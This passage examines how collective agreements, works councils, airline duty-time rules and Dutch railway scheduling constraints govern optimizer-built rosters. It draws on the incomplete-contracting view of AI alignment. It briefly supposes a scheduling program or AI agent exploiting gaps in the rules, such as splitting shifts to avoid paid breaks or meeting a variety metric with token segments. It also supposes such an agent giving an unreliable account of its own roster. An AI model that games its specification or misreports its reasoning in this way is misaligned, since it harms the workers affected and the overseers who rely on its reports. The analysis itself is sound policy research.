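In grievance arbitration, a neutral person decides disputes over what a collective agreement means. Suppose the café's staff have a union contract that includes the rule on paid breaks and uses the timetable agreed between the US Postal Service and the National Association of Letter Carriers. Suppose also that the program has split a barista's day in two to avoid giving a paid break.

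| Step | Longest time allowed | Weekly rosters issued by then |
|---|---|---|
| The barista or a union steward raises the missing break with her supervisor | 14 days after learning of it | 2 |
| The union files a written grievance | 7 days | 3 |
| The union and the local manager meet | 7 days | 4 |
| The union appeals to a team with one member from each side | 7 days | 5 |
| The team decides | 14 days | 7 |
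| The union appeals to arbitration | 14 days | 9 |

The supervisor may settle the matter on the first day. If nobody does, nine weeks can pass before the case joins the queue for a hearing. The barista normally has to work the disputed roster in the meantime, because arbitrators expect employees to follow an order and complain afterwards, unless the order is dangerous or illegal.

At the hearing, the café would argue that neither shift exceeds six hours and that the text is clear. The union would answer that "shift" is as ambiguous as Mittenthal's "day". It would show that managers had always treated a day's work with a short interruption as one shift, and that the rule exists to give people a rest during long days. Mittenthal complained that employers seldom kept scheduling records for long, so hearings on past practice relied on conflicting memories. Software may help the union here, because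 a scheduling program can keep every roster it produces and the union could ask for them.

The wait for a ruling can be long. In *United Steelworkers v. Enterprise Wheel & Car Corp.* (1960), decided on the same day as the Warrior case, a company had dismissed eleven workers on 18 January 1957 and refused to arbitrate until a court ordered it to. The arbitrator ruled on 10 April 1958, nearly fifteen months after the dismissals. In that time, a program like the café's would have issued another 63 rosters. The arbitrator ordered the company to take the men back and pay all but ten days of their lost wages. The Supreme Court upheld the award even though the agreement had expired a year before it. The Court said that an award is legitimate as long as it "draws its essence" from the agreement, and that courts may not overrule an arbitrator merely because they read the contract differently.

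Back pay is a better remedy for a dismissal than for a missed break. At $16 an hour, the paid half-hour is worth $8. If the arbitrator orders the café only to repay that sum, the café loses only the cost of the case, and it keeps $8 for every break that nobody claimed. The rule has in effect been a priced rule, with the price set too low. An order to stop splitting shifts does more, because the café can enter it in the program as a hard rule and apply it from the next roster. A company with hundreds of human managers would have to persuade each of them to follow the order.

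The union could also file a grievance about the barista's changing days. Under the Warrior decision, it would probably get a hearing, but it would probably lose because there is no clause to interpret and the practice looks like managerial convenience.

### Consent before the roster in Germany

German law deals with such changes earlier. Under the Works Constitution Act, employees of any establishment with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council, a body separate from the union. The employer needs the council's consent to the start and end of daily working hours, the timing of breaks, the spread of hours over the week, and temporary overtime. It also needs consent to introduce technical systems that can monitor staff. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board made up of equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. These rights apply where no statute or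 collective agreement settles the matter.

When the rules don't cover a scheduling question, then, the employer has to ask the works council. The council could object to the barista's new days before she worked any of them, and it would not have to prove that the café had broken a promise. Under co-determination, the council can therefore catch side effects that grievance arbitration would miss, provided a member notices them in the draft.

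Review by a works council works less well when rosters change constantly, because a council can review a monthly plan but can hardly review a program that moves shifts every hour. The usual solution is a works agreement that sets general rules in advance and lets the employer schedule freely within them. This saves everyone time, but the original problem of gaps in the rules returns. Many small firms also have no works council, so a café like this one might well lack this protection.

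### When people follow every rule

Employers depend on unwritten conduct as much as workers do. In a work-to-rule, staff protest by doing only what their contracts and the rulebook require. They complete every safety check, including those they usually skip, and start and finish exactly on time. Output often falls, sometimes badly, but the employer can hardly discipline people for obeying its own rules. The tactic works because workplaces normally rely on favours, shortcuts and common sense that no contract lists.

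A manager who used every permission in the agreement to its limit would be doing the same thing to the staff. The roster with exactly eleven hours between shifts is a small example. Staff can retaliate, and that threat gives a union some power over matters the contract omits. If the barista in Stockholm had refused to pay for purchases himself, as he was surely entitled to do, Mona would have had to find another way to stock the café. A scheduling program that minimises the wage bill does not count lost goodwill until it raises costs, and by then staff may have stopped helping out.

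### AI specifications as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by a computer scientist and a legal scholar (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), provides the closest link between this body of law and AI. Economists have long held that nobody can write a contract covering every contingency. People fail to foresee events, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some facts. Sometimes the parties prefer to leave a gap and renegotiate when they know more, or let a third party fill it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find close parallels in the rewards that designers give AI systems, and conclude that errors in those rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

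Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because breaking it does not reduce the reward. A human porter paid per box would walk around it. Her contract does not mention vases, but it contains an implied term, because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her reputation or feel ashamed. The researchers argue that an AI system needs a similar ability to predict what the people around it would condemn, and to count that against an action. A fixed list of norms would not be enough, because most people would forgive the broken vase if the boxes held urgent medical supplies, unless perhaps the vase was sacred to the patients.

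They also borrow a result from the economics of incentives. When an employer can measure only one part of a job, it may do better to reward that part less strongly, so that workers don't neglect the rest. For example, when schools pay teachers by test results, teachers teach to the test. A café that can measure wages to the cent but not the strain on its staff has a similar reason to put less weight on cutting the wage bill. A union might therefore want to bargain over the program's objective as well as its constraints.

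The analogy is weaker when the AI agent manages people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield assume that designer and machine share a goal in principle, and that the designer merely failed to express it. But the employer and union in a collective agreement have partly conflicting interests, and the employer sets up the agent. If the agent moves the barista's days to save money, it may be doing what the owner wants, so understanding the owner's intentions better would not help her. She needs the agent to give weight to what she and the union could reasonably expect, and someone has to require the owner to build it that way.

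Some of the institutions that fill gaps in human contracts would also work better on an agent than others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that external penalties are hard to transfer to machines. Staff can show their disapproval to a supervisor who splits shifts to avoid giving breaks, but if a program does it, their disapproval has an effect only if it reaches the owner. An arbitrator's order transfers much better, as long as the owner has to implement it in the software.

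Past practice falls in between. The records would be better than before, but a practice also requires supervisors to know of it and accept it. Mittenthal notes that department officials cannot bind a whole plant by tolerating a practice. If an AI agent allowed something for a year, an arbitrator would have to decide whether that bound the company or whether a human manager had to know about it.

Disputes about motive usually depend on questioning the manager. An arbitrator who wants to know why a second shift started ten minutes after the first ended can press the supervisor for an answer. A better test may be possible with a conventional scheduling program, by running it again without the rule on breaks. If the ten-minute gap disappears and everything else stays the same, the program added the gap to avoid the break. An AI agent is harder to test this way because the same request can produce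 a different roster each time. Its own explanation of the roster may also be unreliable.

Every procedure described here also needs a person at the first step. Under Warrior's agreement, that step was a conversation between the aggrieved worker and the foreman. If an AI agent has replaced the foreman, the union has to make sure that someone with the power to change the roster is there to have that conversation, or the first two weeks of the timetable will achieve nothing.

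## Computer experiments with rosters limited only by duty-time rules

A union usually files a grievance about a bad roster after somebody has worked it. A computer experiment can show in advance which bad rosters a set of rules allows. The researcher has an optimizer use staff as efficiently as possible, with the rules as its only limits, and then measures a harm the rules are meant to prevent. The most efficient rosters tend to work staff up to those limits, so the result shows how much the rules protect people when the scheduler does no more than they require.

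Airlines suit this experiment well. Their duty-time rules are mostly numerical. All but the smallest airlines already plan their crews' work with optimizers, according to Jeppesen (2023), a company that sells such software. Scientists have also built models that estimate how tired a roster will make its crew.

### Old and new European rules on the same timetables

*Assessing FTL Effectiveness* (Klemets and Magnus, 2025) compared two sets of EU limits on flight and duty time, Subpart Q and the rules that replaced it in 2016. The study used timetables from three calendar weeks for all scheduled passenger fleets with more than 200 flights a week for narrow-body aircraft or 100 for wide-body. A commercial optimizer built crew rosters under each set of rules, with no other restrictions and with crew efficiency as its goal. In *FTL Effectiveness*, a talk on the same project, Klemets (2023) says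 the whole project covered about 400 fleets and 4,800 crew plans, including plans under American and Chinese rules.

Nobody flew these rosters, so the researchers estimated fatigue with a biomathematical model, which predicts alertness from the time of day, hours since waking and missed sleep. The model gives each flight an alertness score, a, between 0 and 10,000. *A Wider Perspective on Reducing Fatigue Risk in Aviation* (Klemets, 2017) presents one version of the risk measure, in which a flight scoring below 5,000 receives ((5,000 − a)/100)² risk points and any other flight receives none. A score of 4,000 therefore adds 100 points and a score of 2,000 adds 900, so the most exhausted crews dominate the total. The risk per flight is the total divided by the number of flights.

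For airlines based in Europe, the talk gives these results:

| | Old rules | Current rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul, risk per flight | 29.82 | 30.77 | +3.2% |
| Short-haul, flying time as a share of time away from base | 17.70% | 17.60% | −0.6% |
| Long-haul, risk per flight | 380.2 | 350.4 | −7.8% |
| Long-haul, flying time as a share of time away from base | 17.30% | 16.10% | −7.0% |

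On long-haul routes, the new rules reduced modelled fatigue, but efficiency fell sharply. On short-haul routes, efficiency fell a little and crews were slightly more tired, which Klemets and Magnus call counterproductive.

The rosters show what the rules permit rather than what airlines actually schedule. Klemets repeats this caveat throughout the talk, including when presenting a roster for one long-haul fleet that disrupts six nights in a row and is legal under the current EU rules.

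The short-haul result needs more caution than the long-haul one. Klemets and Magnus give no margin of error, and a 0.6% change in efficiency is small for a comparison based on three weeks of timetables. One of those weeks was in May 2021, when the pandemic still kept much of Europe's fleet grounded. Both researchers also work for Jeppesen, which sells rostering software and fatigue modelling and stands to benefit from their conclusion that rigid rules work poorly and regulators need a more data-driven approach. An earlier Jeppesen experiment (2011), with seven sets of rules, 300 fleets and more than 2,100 optimizer runs, reached much the same conclusion, but it is hardly independent confirmation.

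### How a stricter rule can make people more tired

In 2017, Klemets asked his audience to consider a ten-hour limit on duties that start between 8 p.m. and 5 a.m. Would a regulator reduce fatigue by cutting the limit to nine and a half hours, or by raising it to ten and a half? Cutting it may increase the total risk, even though it looks safer, because shorter duties mean more duties for the same flights. More duties bring more commuting and briefing, more disrupted nights and a larger sleep debt.

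A simple case shows how this could happen. A night flight takes four hours each way, with 45 minutes on the ground between legs, and each duty includes an hour for briefing and debriefing. A crew that flies out and back is on duty for nine hours and 45 minutes, which a ten-hour limit allows. If the limit drops to nine and a half hours, the crew has to fly out one night, sleep in a hotel during the day and fly back the next night. Each duty lasts five hours, but the same two flights disrupt two nights of the crew's sleep instead of one.

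A longer minimum rest can also push work further into the hours when people are sleepiest. A crew that finishes at ten in the morning can start again at seven in the evening under a nine-hour minimum, but not until ten at night under a twelve-hour one.

These are possible explanations. Klemets and Magnus do not say which rule raised short-haul fatigue, and in 2023 Klemets still listed identifying which rules to "praise/blame" as future work. The 2016 reform also changed many rules at once, so a loosened limit could have raised fatigue while a tightened one reduced efficiency. In that case, stricter rules would not have caused the rise in fatigue.

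Duty-time rules guarantee hours of rest but not sleep, because a hard rule guarantees only the quantity it measures. The same problem can arise in a shop, where a cap on shift length may give a barista more shifts, and therefore more journeys to work, for the same weekly hours.

### What crews reported on real flights

EU law requires the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to review whether its duty-time rules keep crews alert. *A Large-Scale European Union Study of Aircrew Fatigue* (Sallinen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2020), the first field study for this review, followed 392 pilots and cabin crew from 24 airlines for up to 14 days each. Participants kept a sleep diary, wore a wrist device that recorded their movements, and rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 shortly before descent began. On this scale, 7 means sleepy but able to stay awake without effort, and 9 means fighting sleep.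 The study counted a rating of 7 or more as high fatigue.

Crews reported high fatigue on 15% of day duties, 19% of early starts, 31% of late finishes and 34% of night duties. The figure was 41% for nights longer than ten hours and 32% for shorter ones. But when the researchers compared one duty per person and adjusted for age, gender and job, the odds of high fatigue were only 1.06 times as high on long nights as on short ones (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.85). This interval is too wide to prove that length makes no difference, and Sallinen and colleagues warn against that conclusion. The result does suggest that the ten-hour threshold, at which the rules required extra precautions, was a poor way to identify the tiring nights.

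EASA concluded in *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitation (FTL) Report* that "prescriptive limits alone are not sufficient to prevent high fatigue during night flights". It then amended its standards in *Annex I to ED Decision 2023/023/R* (2023), which requires airlines to actively manage fatigue on late finishes as well as on night duties of more than ten hours, taking into account the duties and rest periods around them. The amended text keeps the ten-hour threshold for night duties, although a later report for EASA describes the change as covering all of them.

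That report is part of a second field study of more than 220 crew members at eight airlines, according to ASDNews' *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitation for Aircrew Members* (2025). Sallinen, Åkerstedt and colleagues (2025) found in *Merge of the Results of the Current and Previous Contract* that 40% of duties longer than 13 hours that began at a favourable time of day ended in high fatigue, compared with 16% of ordinary daytime duties. The rate was highest, close to 70%, for overnight duties longer than 11 hours flown by crews whose body clocks had not settled in any time zone, though the study included few of these duties.

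Roelen, Marsman and van Drongelen (2025), in *Effectiveness of the Current Flight and Duty Time Limitations*, judged from both studies that the basic design of the rules is sound, because fatigue rises with the length of a duty and the number of flights in it. But they warned that further restrictions on either "could be ineffective", because so many factors interact. *Study of EU flight-duty time limits and rest requirements* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), a partner in the research, is more positive and calls the current limits "largely effective". That description is generous, because crews on long nights still report high fatigue about two times in five, though fatigue would presumably be worse without the limits.

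Both the field studies and the computer experiments indicate that considerable fatigue remains under limits on hours. But the field studies cannot confirm the 3.2% increase, because they did not observe crews under the old rules. They also observed rosters that airlines had chosen to fly, and Sallinen and colleagues note that the most extreme legal schedules did not appear in their data. The computer experiments produce those schedules, but can only estimate with a model how tiring they would be.

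An airline may not hear about such fatigue from its crews. *Flight crew evaluation of the flight time limitations regulation* (Efthymiou, Whiston and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 794 pilots and cabin crew in which 81.7% said they had worked while fatigued and 73.2% said they had never reported fatigue to their airline. People with a grievance about fatigue may have been more likely to answer, but the result suggests that complaints are an unreliable way to find gaps in the rules, even in a heavily regulated and unionised industry.

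### Negotiated limits on top of the legal ones

Collective bargaining accounts for part of the difference between the rosters the law permits and those airlines fly. EASA (2023) confirms that where a collective agreement protects crews better than the EU rules, the agreement takes precedence. An airline's optimizer then has to satisfy both the agreement and the EU rules.

The evidence on how well this works is mostly testimony. In *EASA Flight Time Limitations*, Roberts collected accounts from British pilots about a year after the new rules became mandatory. A first officer at a regional airline said that a scheduling agreement stricter than the legal maximum gave crews "a degree of protection", but she thought fatigue reports had increased because the rules now allowed six early starts in a row. A long-haul first officer called his company's agreement "fairly strong", but felt that long-standing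 protections had gone and that pilots now had to judge their own fitness. A captain at a low-cost airline said that longer early days with several flights had left even younger pilots complaining of fatigue. Roberts works for the pilots' union BALPA, which chose the four anonymous accounts it published, so they illustrate how an agreement can help but can't establish how often it does.

The effect of an agreement would be fairly easy to measure by running the optimizer twice on an airline's timetable, once with the legal limits alone and once with the agreement added, and comparing the modelled fatigue. The EU experiment deliberately left agreements out to isolate the effect of regulation.

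### Putting a price on fatigue

Jeppesen's remedy, described in *Fatigue Risk Management Best Practice in Crew Mangement Process* (2019), is to include fatigue in the optimizer's objective. Rules from the regulator and the union remain hard constraints, but the optimizer also penalizes tiring flights, so it tends to avoid tiring patterns that no rule forbids.

Klemets tested this on the timetables of four short-haul fleets under the old EU rules. For each timetable, the optimizer built one roster without considering fatigue, one with a small penalty for it, and one with a small reward for it. The table shows the modelled risk per flight. The airline did not use any of these rosters.

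| Timetable | Fatigue ignored | Fatigue penalised | Fatigue rewarded | Efficiency lost to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France A320 | 20 | 11 | 25 | 0.25% |
| Lufthansa A320 | 26 | 17 | 33 | 1.2% |
| KLM 737 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 0.13% |
| SunExpress 737 | 242 | 223 | 249 | 1.2% |

For three of the four fleets, a small change to the objective reduced the score by between a third and a half, while the EU's reform of the rules changed the short-haul average by about 3%. This strengthens the case for unions to bargain over the objective as well as the rules. The exception was SunExpress, which started with a very high risk that the penalty reduced by only 7.9%, perhaps because its timetable contains many flights at bad hours, which no roster can change.

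These figures are weak evidence because the same kind of model guided the optimizer and scored the result. A 50% fall in the score means a 50% fall in fatigue only if the model is accurate for the rosters that the optimizer picks. Because the model is imperfect, the search will favour rosters for which it underestimates fatigue. For example, the model may assume that a pilot sleeps through a rest period that she in fact spends commuting or looking after a baby. The optimizer would then tend to use more rest periods of that kind.

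*Safety Performance Metrics and Benchmark* (Aeschbach, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) offers some reassurance about the Boeing Alertness Model, which Klemets also used. The model's predictions agreed well with crews' own ratings from the second field study for daytime duties of 11 hours or more, but somewhat overestimated the chance of high fatigue on shorter ones. However, the researchers gave the model the crews' recorded sleep, whereas airlines normally use the model's own estimates of when people sleep. Good agreement on ordinary rosters also doesn't prove that the model is right about optimized ones. Checking the result with a second model would help less than it seems to, because the Boeing model and a leading alternative gave closely correlated results (r = 0.91) on the same data and may share the same errors. Ratings from crews who work the optimized rosters would be a better check.

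The score also doesn't measure harms other than fatigue. One such harm is the loss of promised free time, and Jeppesen has developed a separate measure for it, the share of that time that crews keep after later changes to the roster. Changes within the published working hours do not lower this share, so an airline could improve its result by publishing longer hours than it expects to need.

A fatigue penalty therefore works best within hard limits. *Adding Human Physiology to the Airline Crew Scheduling Process* (Müllern-Aspegren, Karlsson and Klemets, 2017) lists "fewer and simpler rules" among the benefits of adding a fatigue model, but every rule an airline removes makes crews more dependent on the model's accuracy.

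Jeppesen's 2023 newsletter estimated that the current EU rules leave room for either 16% less risk at the same efficiency or 18% more efficiency at the same risk. The talk shows that this estimate comes from only three long-haul fleets, which the newsletter doesn't mention. If the estimate holds more widely, an airline that chooses the weight on fatigue can take the whole gain as extra flying rather than lower risk. A union would want a say in that weight and a rule against changing it without consent.

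### Testing a draft before signing it

The same method could help negotiators. *The Best Rest* (Hellerström, Eriksson and colleagues, 2010) describes how to improve a set of rules by building three rosters for one timetable. The first is limited only by the rules. The second has no rules on hours, only a minimum level of predicted alertness, and shows how efficient a roster could be while still protecting crews. The third is a stress test, in which the optimizer is rewarded for producing the most tiring rosters that the rules allow. Researchers look for the patterns behind the worst flights, draft a rule against them and run the optimizer again. They also check which existing rules the alertness-based roster breaks most often, since those rules may be expensive while giving crews little protection.

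The researchers tried this on China's rules, using the timetable of China Southern Airlines. Over three rounds they tested nine changes and kept five. Average flying time per working day rose by 6%, from 5 hours 59 minutes to 6 hours 21 minutes, and predicted alertness on the most tiring flights improved by 250 to 700 points on the 10,000-point scale. Three of the changes added or tightened limits, including a ban on reporting for duty more than once in 24 hours. The other two relaxed the limits on flying time and minimum rest. Because the looser rest rule allowed some shorter rests, the researchers capped the length of the duties that followed them. The researchers, who worked for Jeppesen and Boeing, cautioned that nobody had yet fully validated the model in airline operations.

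The stress test is probably the most useful of the three rosters for a union. Running the employer's own program on a draft reveals only the gaps that save money now, but a stress test finds the worst that the draft allows, including patterns that may become profitable later. At the café, an optimizer rewarded for every missed break would have found the ten-minute gap between shifts before anyone signed the rule. Cost-minimising runs can then show what closing each gap would cost. These runs should test the whole draft after each concession, as the Chinese case shows. Planners at the Dutch railways tested rules with an optimizer during negotiations.

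The computing power needed is manageable. The 4,800 plans in the EU project took a little over 15,000 hours of processor time, or about three hours each. It is harder for a union to get access to the software, staffing data and demand forecasts, because the employer usually owns them. The union would need a right to run its own tests, or an expert whom both sides trust.

The parties also have to agree on what to measure. Aviation's models draw on decades of sleep research, but no comparable model predicts when a barista's childcare will fall through. Simple counts of how often her working days change, how many short gaps divide her shifts and how many weekends she has to keep free would still detect many problems. A stress test will search only for the harms the parties list, so her colleagues should help draw up the list.

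## Negotiated rules inside the Dutch railways' scheduling system

In 2002, the management and works council of Netherlands Railways (NS), the country's main passenger operator, agreed on limits to how a scheduling program could divide the work of more than 6,500 drivers and conductors. NS built these limits into the program and, unlike the airline experiments, produced schedules that people worked.

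### Circling the church

NS planners built duties largely by hand until 2000, when the company began to use a program called TURNI. A duty is one person's work for one day, a series of train trips that starts and ends at the same depot. Management wanted trains to run on time, but when crews change trains often, one late train delays the next, which has to wait for its driver or conductor. NS therefore planned to keep staff on fewer routes and, in principle, to let them change trains only at the meal break. Staff called the resulting duties, which TURNI generated, "Church Circles" because working them felt like going round and round the village church.

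*Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways* (Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues, 2004) reports that the unions took part in preparing this plan and that no obstacles seemed to remain. Staff turned against it early in 2001, when they saw the details. They complained most about monotony. Conductors also objected that a few depots would get most of the work on lines with a lot of passenger aggression. The depot in The Hague, for example, covered the entire line through Zoetermeer. These were side effects of a plan designed mainly for punctuality, and staff could not judge them until the general principles had become actual days of work.

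The unions had also misjudged their members. Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, reports in *Rail unions threaten strikes as arbitration fails* (2001) that in March union members rejected a plan their leaders had proposed jointly with management. A committee appointed by the transport minister advised NS to postpone the new duties. NS refused, and a court ruled in its favour. Strikes stopped the trains in the first half of April.

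Management and two union federations signed a deal on 23 April. The Church Circles would start on 10 June as planned, but the works council could draft an alternative. The alternative could not require extra money or resources, and it had to include measures against delays and allow for growing passenger numbers (Eurofound, *New agreement reached at Dutch railways*, 2001). If management rejected it, the dispute would go to binding arbitration. Members of the largest union voted this deal down too, but NS introduced the Church Circles anyway (Eurofound, *New roster introduced at Dutch Railways despite rejection by largest union*, 2001).

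The works council hired two consultancies, one with experience of social conflicts and one, ORTEC, with expertise in logistics. The project began with discussions among 700 staff from all the depots, who mainly asked for more variety. Then 300 people, chosen at random, met in four groups of 75 for several two-day conferences. Meanwhile, specialists from ORTEC and NS ran TURNI hundreds of times. They translated the preferences from each conference into settings for the program and took the results back to the next one. The results included how many duties an idea would require, how often staff would change trains and how many routes each depot would cover.

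By the spring of 2002 there were five main alternatives. On 22 May the works council chose "Sharing Sweet and Sour", and the two sides used TURNI again while they settled the exact limits. The rules took effect on 15 December 2002.

Abbink and colleagues credit this combination of conferences and computer runs for the agreement. The runs showed what each demand would cost, which made it harder for either side to exaggerate. They also gave staff actual duties to react to, which the Church Circles negotiations had provided too late. But the runs searched for efficient duties under each set of rules, and the published account doesn't mention anything like the stress test proposed for airlines.

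### How the agreement entered the program

In this agreement, "sweet" work means varied routes and Intercity trains, and "sour" work means mainly old trains and lines with a lot of aggression. The rules set limits for each of the 29 depots, such as a minimum number of routes and a maximum share of work on lines with a lot of aggression. They also limit how much the depots may differ.

TURNI uses a set-covering model, which picks the cheapest collection of duties that covers every trip. Let xₐ be 1 if the plan uses duty d and 0 if it does not, writing the duty's number as a subscript in each case. To keep the notation simple, call this x(d). The program then has to

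minimise Σ cost(d)·x(d)

subject to Σ a(t,d)·x(d) ≥ 1 for every trip t,

and Σ b(c,d)·x(d) ≤ u(c) for every additional rule c.

Each sum runs over all possible duties. The number a(t,d) is 1 if duty d includes trip t and 0 if it doesn't, so the first condition requires at least one duty to cover each trip. In the second condition, b(c,d) is what duty d contributes to the quantity that rule c limits, and u(c) is the limit. The cost mainly reflects the number of duties, because someone has to work each one.

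There are far too many possible duties to list in advance, so TURNI generates promising ones, selects a plan from them, uses the result to look for better duties, and repeats. For one Tuesday with 14,678 driver trips, it found a plan with 971 duties in about four hours and one with 965 after almost fifteen hours.

Negotiated rules enter this process at two points. The ordinary collective labour agreement contains rules on single duties, such as the requirement for a meal break at a suitable time and place. TURNI applies these when it generates duties, so a duty that breaks one never becomes an option. Sharing Sweet and Sour concerns whole depots, so its limits go into the second condition. A limit on average duty length shows how. If ℓ(d) is the length of duty d and the average at a depot may not exceed eight hours, the rule becomes

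Σ (ℓ(d) − 8)·x(d) ≤ 0,

where the sum covers that depot's duties. A duty of eight and a half hours adds 0.5 to the total, and one of seven and a half hours takes 0.5 away, so the plan may use both.

The limits on differences between depots are harder to write this way because the agreement expresses them as standard deviations, which measure how far the depots typically lie from their average and are not simple sums over duties. TURNI can also discourage an unfair division, without forbidding it, by adding a penalty to the schedule's cost.

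The rules were too complex for planners to apply efficiently by hand. The employer's scheduling software allowed the works council to have a more detailed agreement than it could have had with human planners, but it also made the agreement depend on that software and on whoever enters the limits.

### Measuring variety

Staff had asked above all for variety, so the negotiators needed a number for it. They used Repetition-in-Duty, which divides the number of route segments in a duty by the number of different routes:

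Repetition-in-Duty = route segments ÷ different routes.

A duty with six segments on six different routes scores 1, and a duty with six segments on the same route scores 6. The agreement required the average score to be below 2.7 over all duties and below 3.0 at each depot.

A program could meet these caps without giving anyone much variety. Suppose a conductor works six segments, going back and forth on two routes, for a score of 6 ÷ 2 = 3.0. Adding one short segment on a third route lowers the score to 7 ÷ 3 = 2.33, although her day has hardly changed. If she also has to travel back along the third route, the score is 8 ÷ 3 = 2.67, still below both caps. The measure counts routes but not the time spent on them, so ten minutes on a new route improve the score as much as two hours.

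The averages leave a second gap. Suppose a depot has four duties that score 5, 2, 2 and 2. Their average is 2.75, which is below the depot cap, even though the first duty could consist of ten segments on only two routes. Other depots would have to score lower to keep the overall average under 2.7. If all the depot's staff rotate through the four duties, each of them gets the monotonous one only occasionally, but the average would be the same if one group always worked it.

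No source reports that TURNI or its users exploited the formula in either way. Extra segments also take time, so the program would add them only if the cap was preventing a cheaper plan. Figures in *Crew Planning at Netherlands Railways* (Breugem, 2020) suggest that the cap was not doing so at Utrecht, one of the largest depots. Breugem, whose doctoral research drew on the railway's data, used four sets of 69 to 115 duties each. The table compares the averages for these sets with the limits in his study, which included a stricter repetition cap of 2.5.

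| Measure | Limit | Averages in the four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Duty length | At most 8 hours | 7.89 to 7.98 hours |
| Repetition | At most 2.5 | 2.05 to 2.12 |
| Work with a high risk of aggression | At most 18% | 9.4% to 15.2% |
| Work on double-decker trains | At most 40% | 34.4% to 38.5% |
| Attractive work, mostly Intercity trains | At least 35% | 40.3% to 44.9% |

Repetition was well below its cap, so a token segment would probably have saved no money. The low score doesn't rule out such segments, because they lower the score themselves, but a small depot with few routes nearby would be a better place to look for them. Average duty length, by contrast, was within two minutes of its limit in three of the four sets, as one would expect when longer duties let the railway run its trains with fewer people. A human planner filling eight-hour days might also have come close to the limit.

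### What the railway gained

For the 2004 timetable, NS had 3.2% more work to cover than in 2003 but needed only 1.2% more duties. Abbink and colleagues value the difference at more than $7 million a year. A program that only minimised cost would have kept all of this gain, but management gave up part of it to make the schedules more acceptable to staff. The remaining savings were about $4.8 million, or 1.2% of personnel costs.

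These savings show that NS could become more efficient while following the new rules, but not that the rules were cheaper than the Church Circles. The comparison is between 2003 and 2004, and the new rules were already in force in both years.

The railway also began looking for constraints it could relax. For 2005 it aimed to cut costs by about another 3.5%, with about 2.5 percentage points of that coming from relaxed constraints. One option was to cut the time allowed for changing trains from 25 minutes to 20, which analysts expected to do little harm to punctuality. A works council would need to know the shadow prices of such constraints to judge what a concession is worth.

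Punctuality rose gradually from about 80% to about 85% after the rules took effect, counting trains no more than three minutes late as on time. Abbink and colleagues caution that NS also introduced more reliable trains in this period and the government stepped up track maintenance. The rise is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the rules, though it does show that more varied duties did not prevent punctuality from improving.

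Traffic controllers were less happy because the new duties were more complex, which made it harder to put together workable duties for the rest of the day after a serious disruption. This was another side effect, and it affected people whose work the agreement did not cover. The main indicators in the negotiations had included the number of train changes, but not how easily controllers could repair a disrupted plan.

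Of the five authors who reported these results, two worked for NS, one for TURNI's developer and one for ORTEC, so most had a stake in them. They write that the rules improved staff motivation, but they give no survey results or absence figures. Breugem's claim that the rules ended the strikes is too simple, because Eurofound reported in July 2001 that staff were tolerating the Church Circles, well over a year before Sharing Sweet and Sour took effect. The promise of new rules may have calmed the dispute as much as the rules themselves did.

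Sharing the sour work only moved it to other people. Other depots took over some of the duties through Zoetermeer, which staff in The Hague considered a great improvement, but conductors from those depots now faced the aggression instead. If the timetable stays the same, a rule about who works on a dangerous line does not change the total exposure. Reducing that would take a different kind of clause, such as one on staffing levels or security.

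### When equal shares make worse rosters

After TURNI has divided the duties among the depots, planners at each depot combine them into rosters. Staff work in groups, and everyone in a group rotates through the same weeks, so they all do the same work in the long run. The planners also try to give each group a similar share of sweet and sour work. In the Utrecht study, Breugem examines the effects of making these shares as equal as possible.

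He gave each possible set of rosters two penalty scores. The fairness penalty measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest averages on each of the five measures in the table, and each measure had its own weight. A ten-minute gap in average duty length counted as much as a five-percentage-point gap in work with a risk of aggression. The attractiveness penalty measured the quality of the rosters, adding 30 points for every rest shorter than 16 hours and further points for weeks with more than their share of unpleasant work. The hard rules included at least 12 hours of rest after most duties, 14 after a night duty, and at most 45 hours of work in a week.

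An optimizer then found the most attractive rosters for each level of fairness. In the first of the four cases, moving from the least to the most equal of these solutions cut the fairness penalty from 30 to 16 and raised the attractiveness penalty from 1,104 to 1,175, or about 6%. Across the four cases, closing the first 65% of the fairness gap caused between 8% and 41% of the total loss in attractiveness, and closing the last 35% caused the rest. Breugem warns decision makers not to "over-optimize" fairness.

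The solution that was fairest by the negotiated measure worsened rosters most for groups that worked a mixture of early, late and night duties, while groups with only late and night duties lost little or even gained. The mixed groups can take any kind of duty, so they are probably the easiest place to put the duties needed to equalise the averages. Breugem points out that these employees had already accepted irregular hours.

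This was not specification gaming in the sense of a loophole that saved money. The program did what the measure required, but the measure left out the rest of the roster. Breugem proves that equal shares are the best division if every group benefits from sweet and sour work in the same way. If they don't, the worst possible loss, as a fraction of the greatest total benefit, is

1 − (size of the smallest group ÷ total number of employees).

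In a simplified model, equal shares could remove at most half of the possible benefit when 50 employees are split into two groups of 25, and up to 80% when they are split into groups of 10 and 40. These are worst cases, and the losses in the Utrecht rosters were far smaller, but they give a reason to prefer a few groups of similar size.

Breugem scored attractiveness with a formula and did not ask the Utrecht staff which rosters they preferred. They might think equal treatment is worth a 6% loss. He mentions an earlier NS pilot in which staff compared rosters without knowing who had made them and preferred computer-generated ones to handmade ones. A similar comparison between the fairest rosters and slightly less equal ones would test his conclusion directly.

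### What has become of the rules

NS still uses Sharing Sweet and Sour, but it applies the rules to a generic annual plan and to depots as a whole. In his doctoral thesis, *Optimising Fair Work Allocation*, which NS partly funded, van Rossum (2025) writes that the rules "do not always achieve their intended aims". He gives two reasons, and neither involves anyone exploiting the rules' wording.

The rules constrain the yearly plan, but planners revise the duties in the weeks before staff work them because maintenance work and events alter the timetable. Van Rossum, Dollevoet and Huisman (2022), in *Operational Railway Crew Scheduling with Equity Concerns*, note that NS does not explicitly enforce the rules during these revisions, so it is unclear how far the final duties comply. An AI agent that adjusts rosters every day would widen this gap in enforcement unless it checked the negotiated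 limits after each change.

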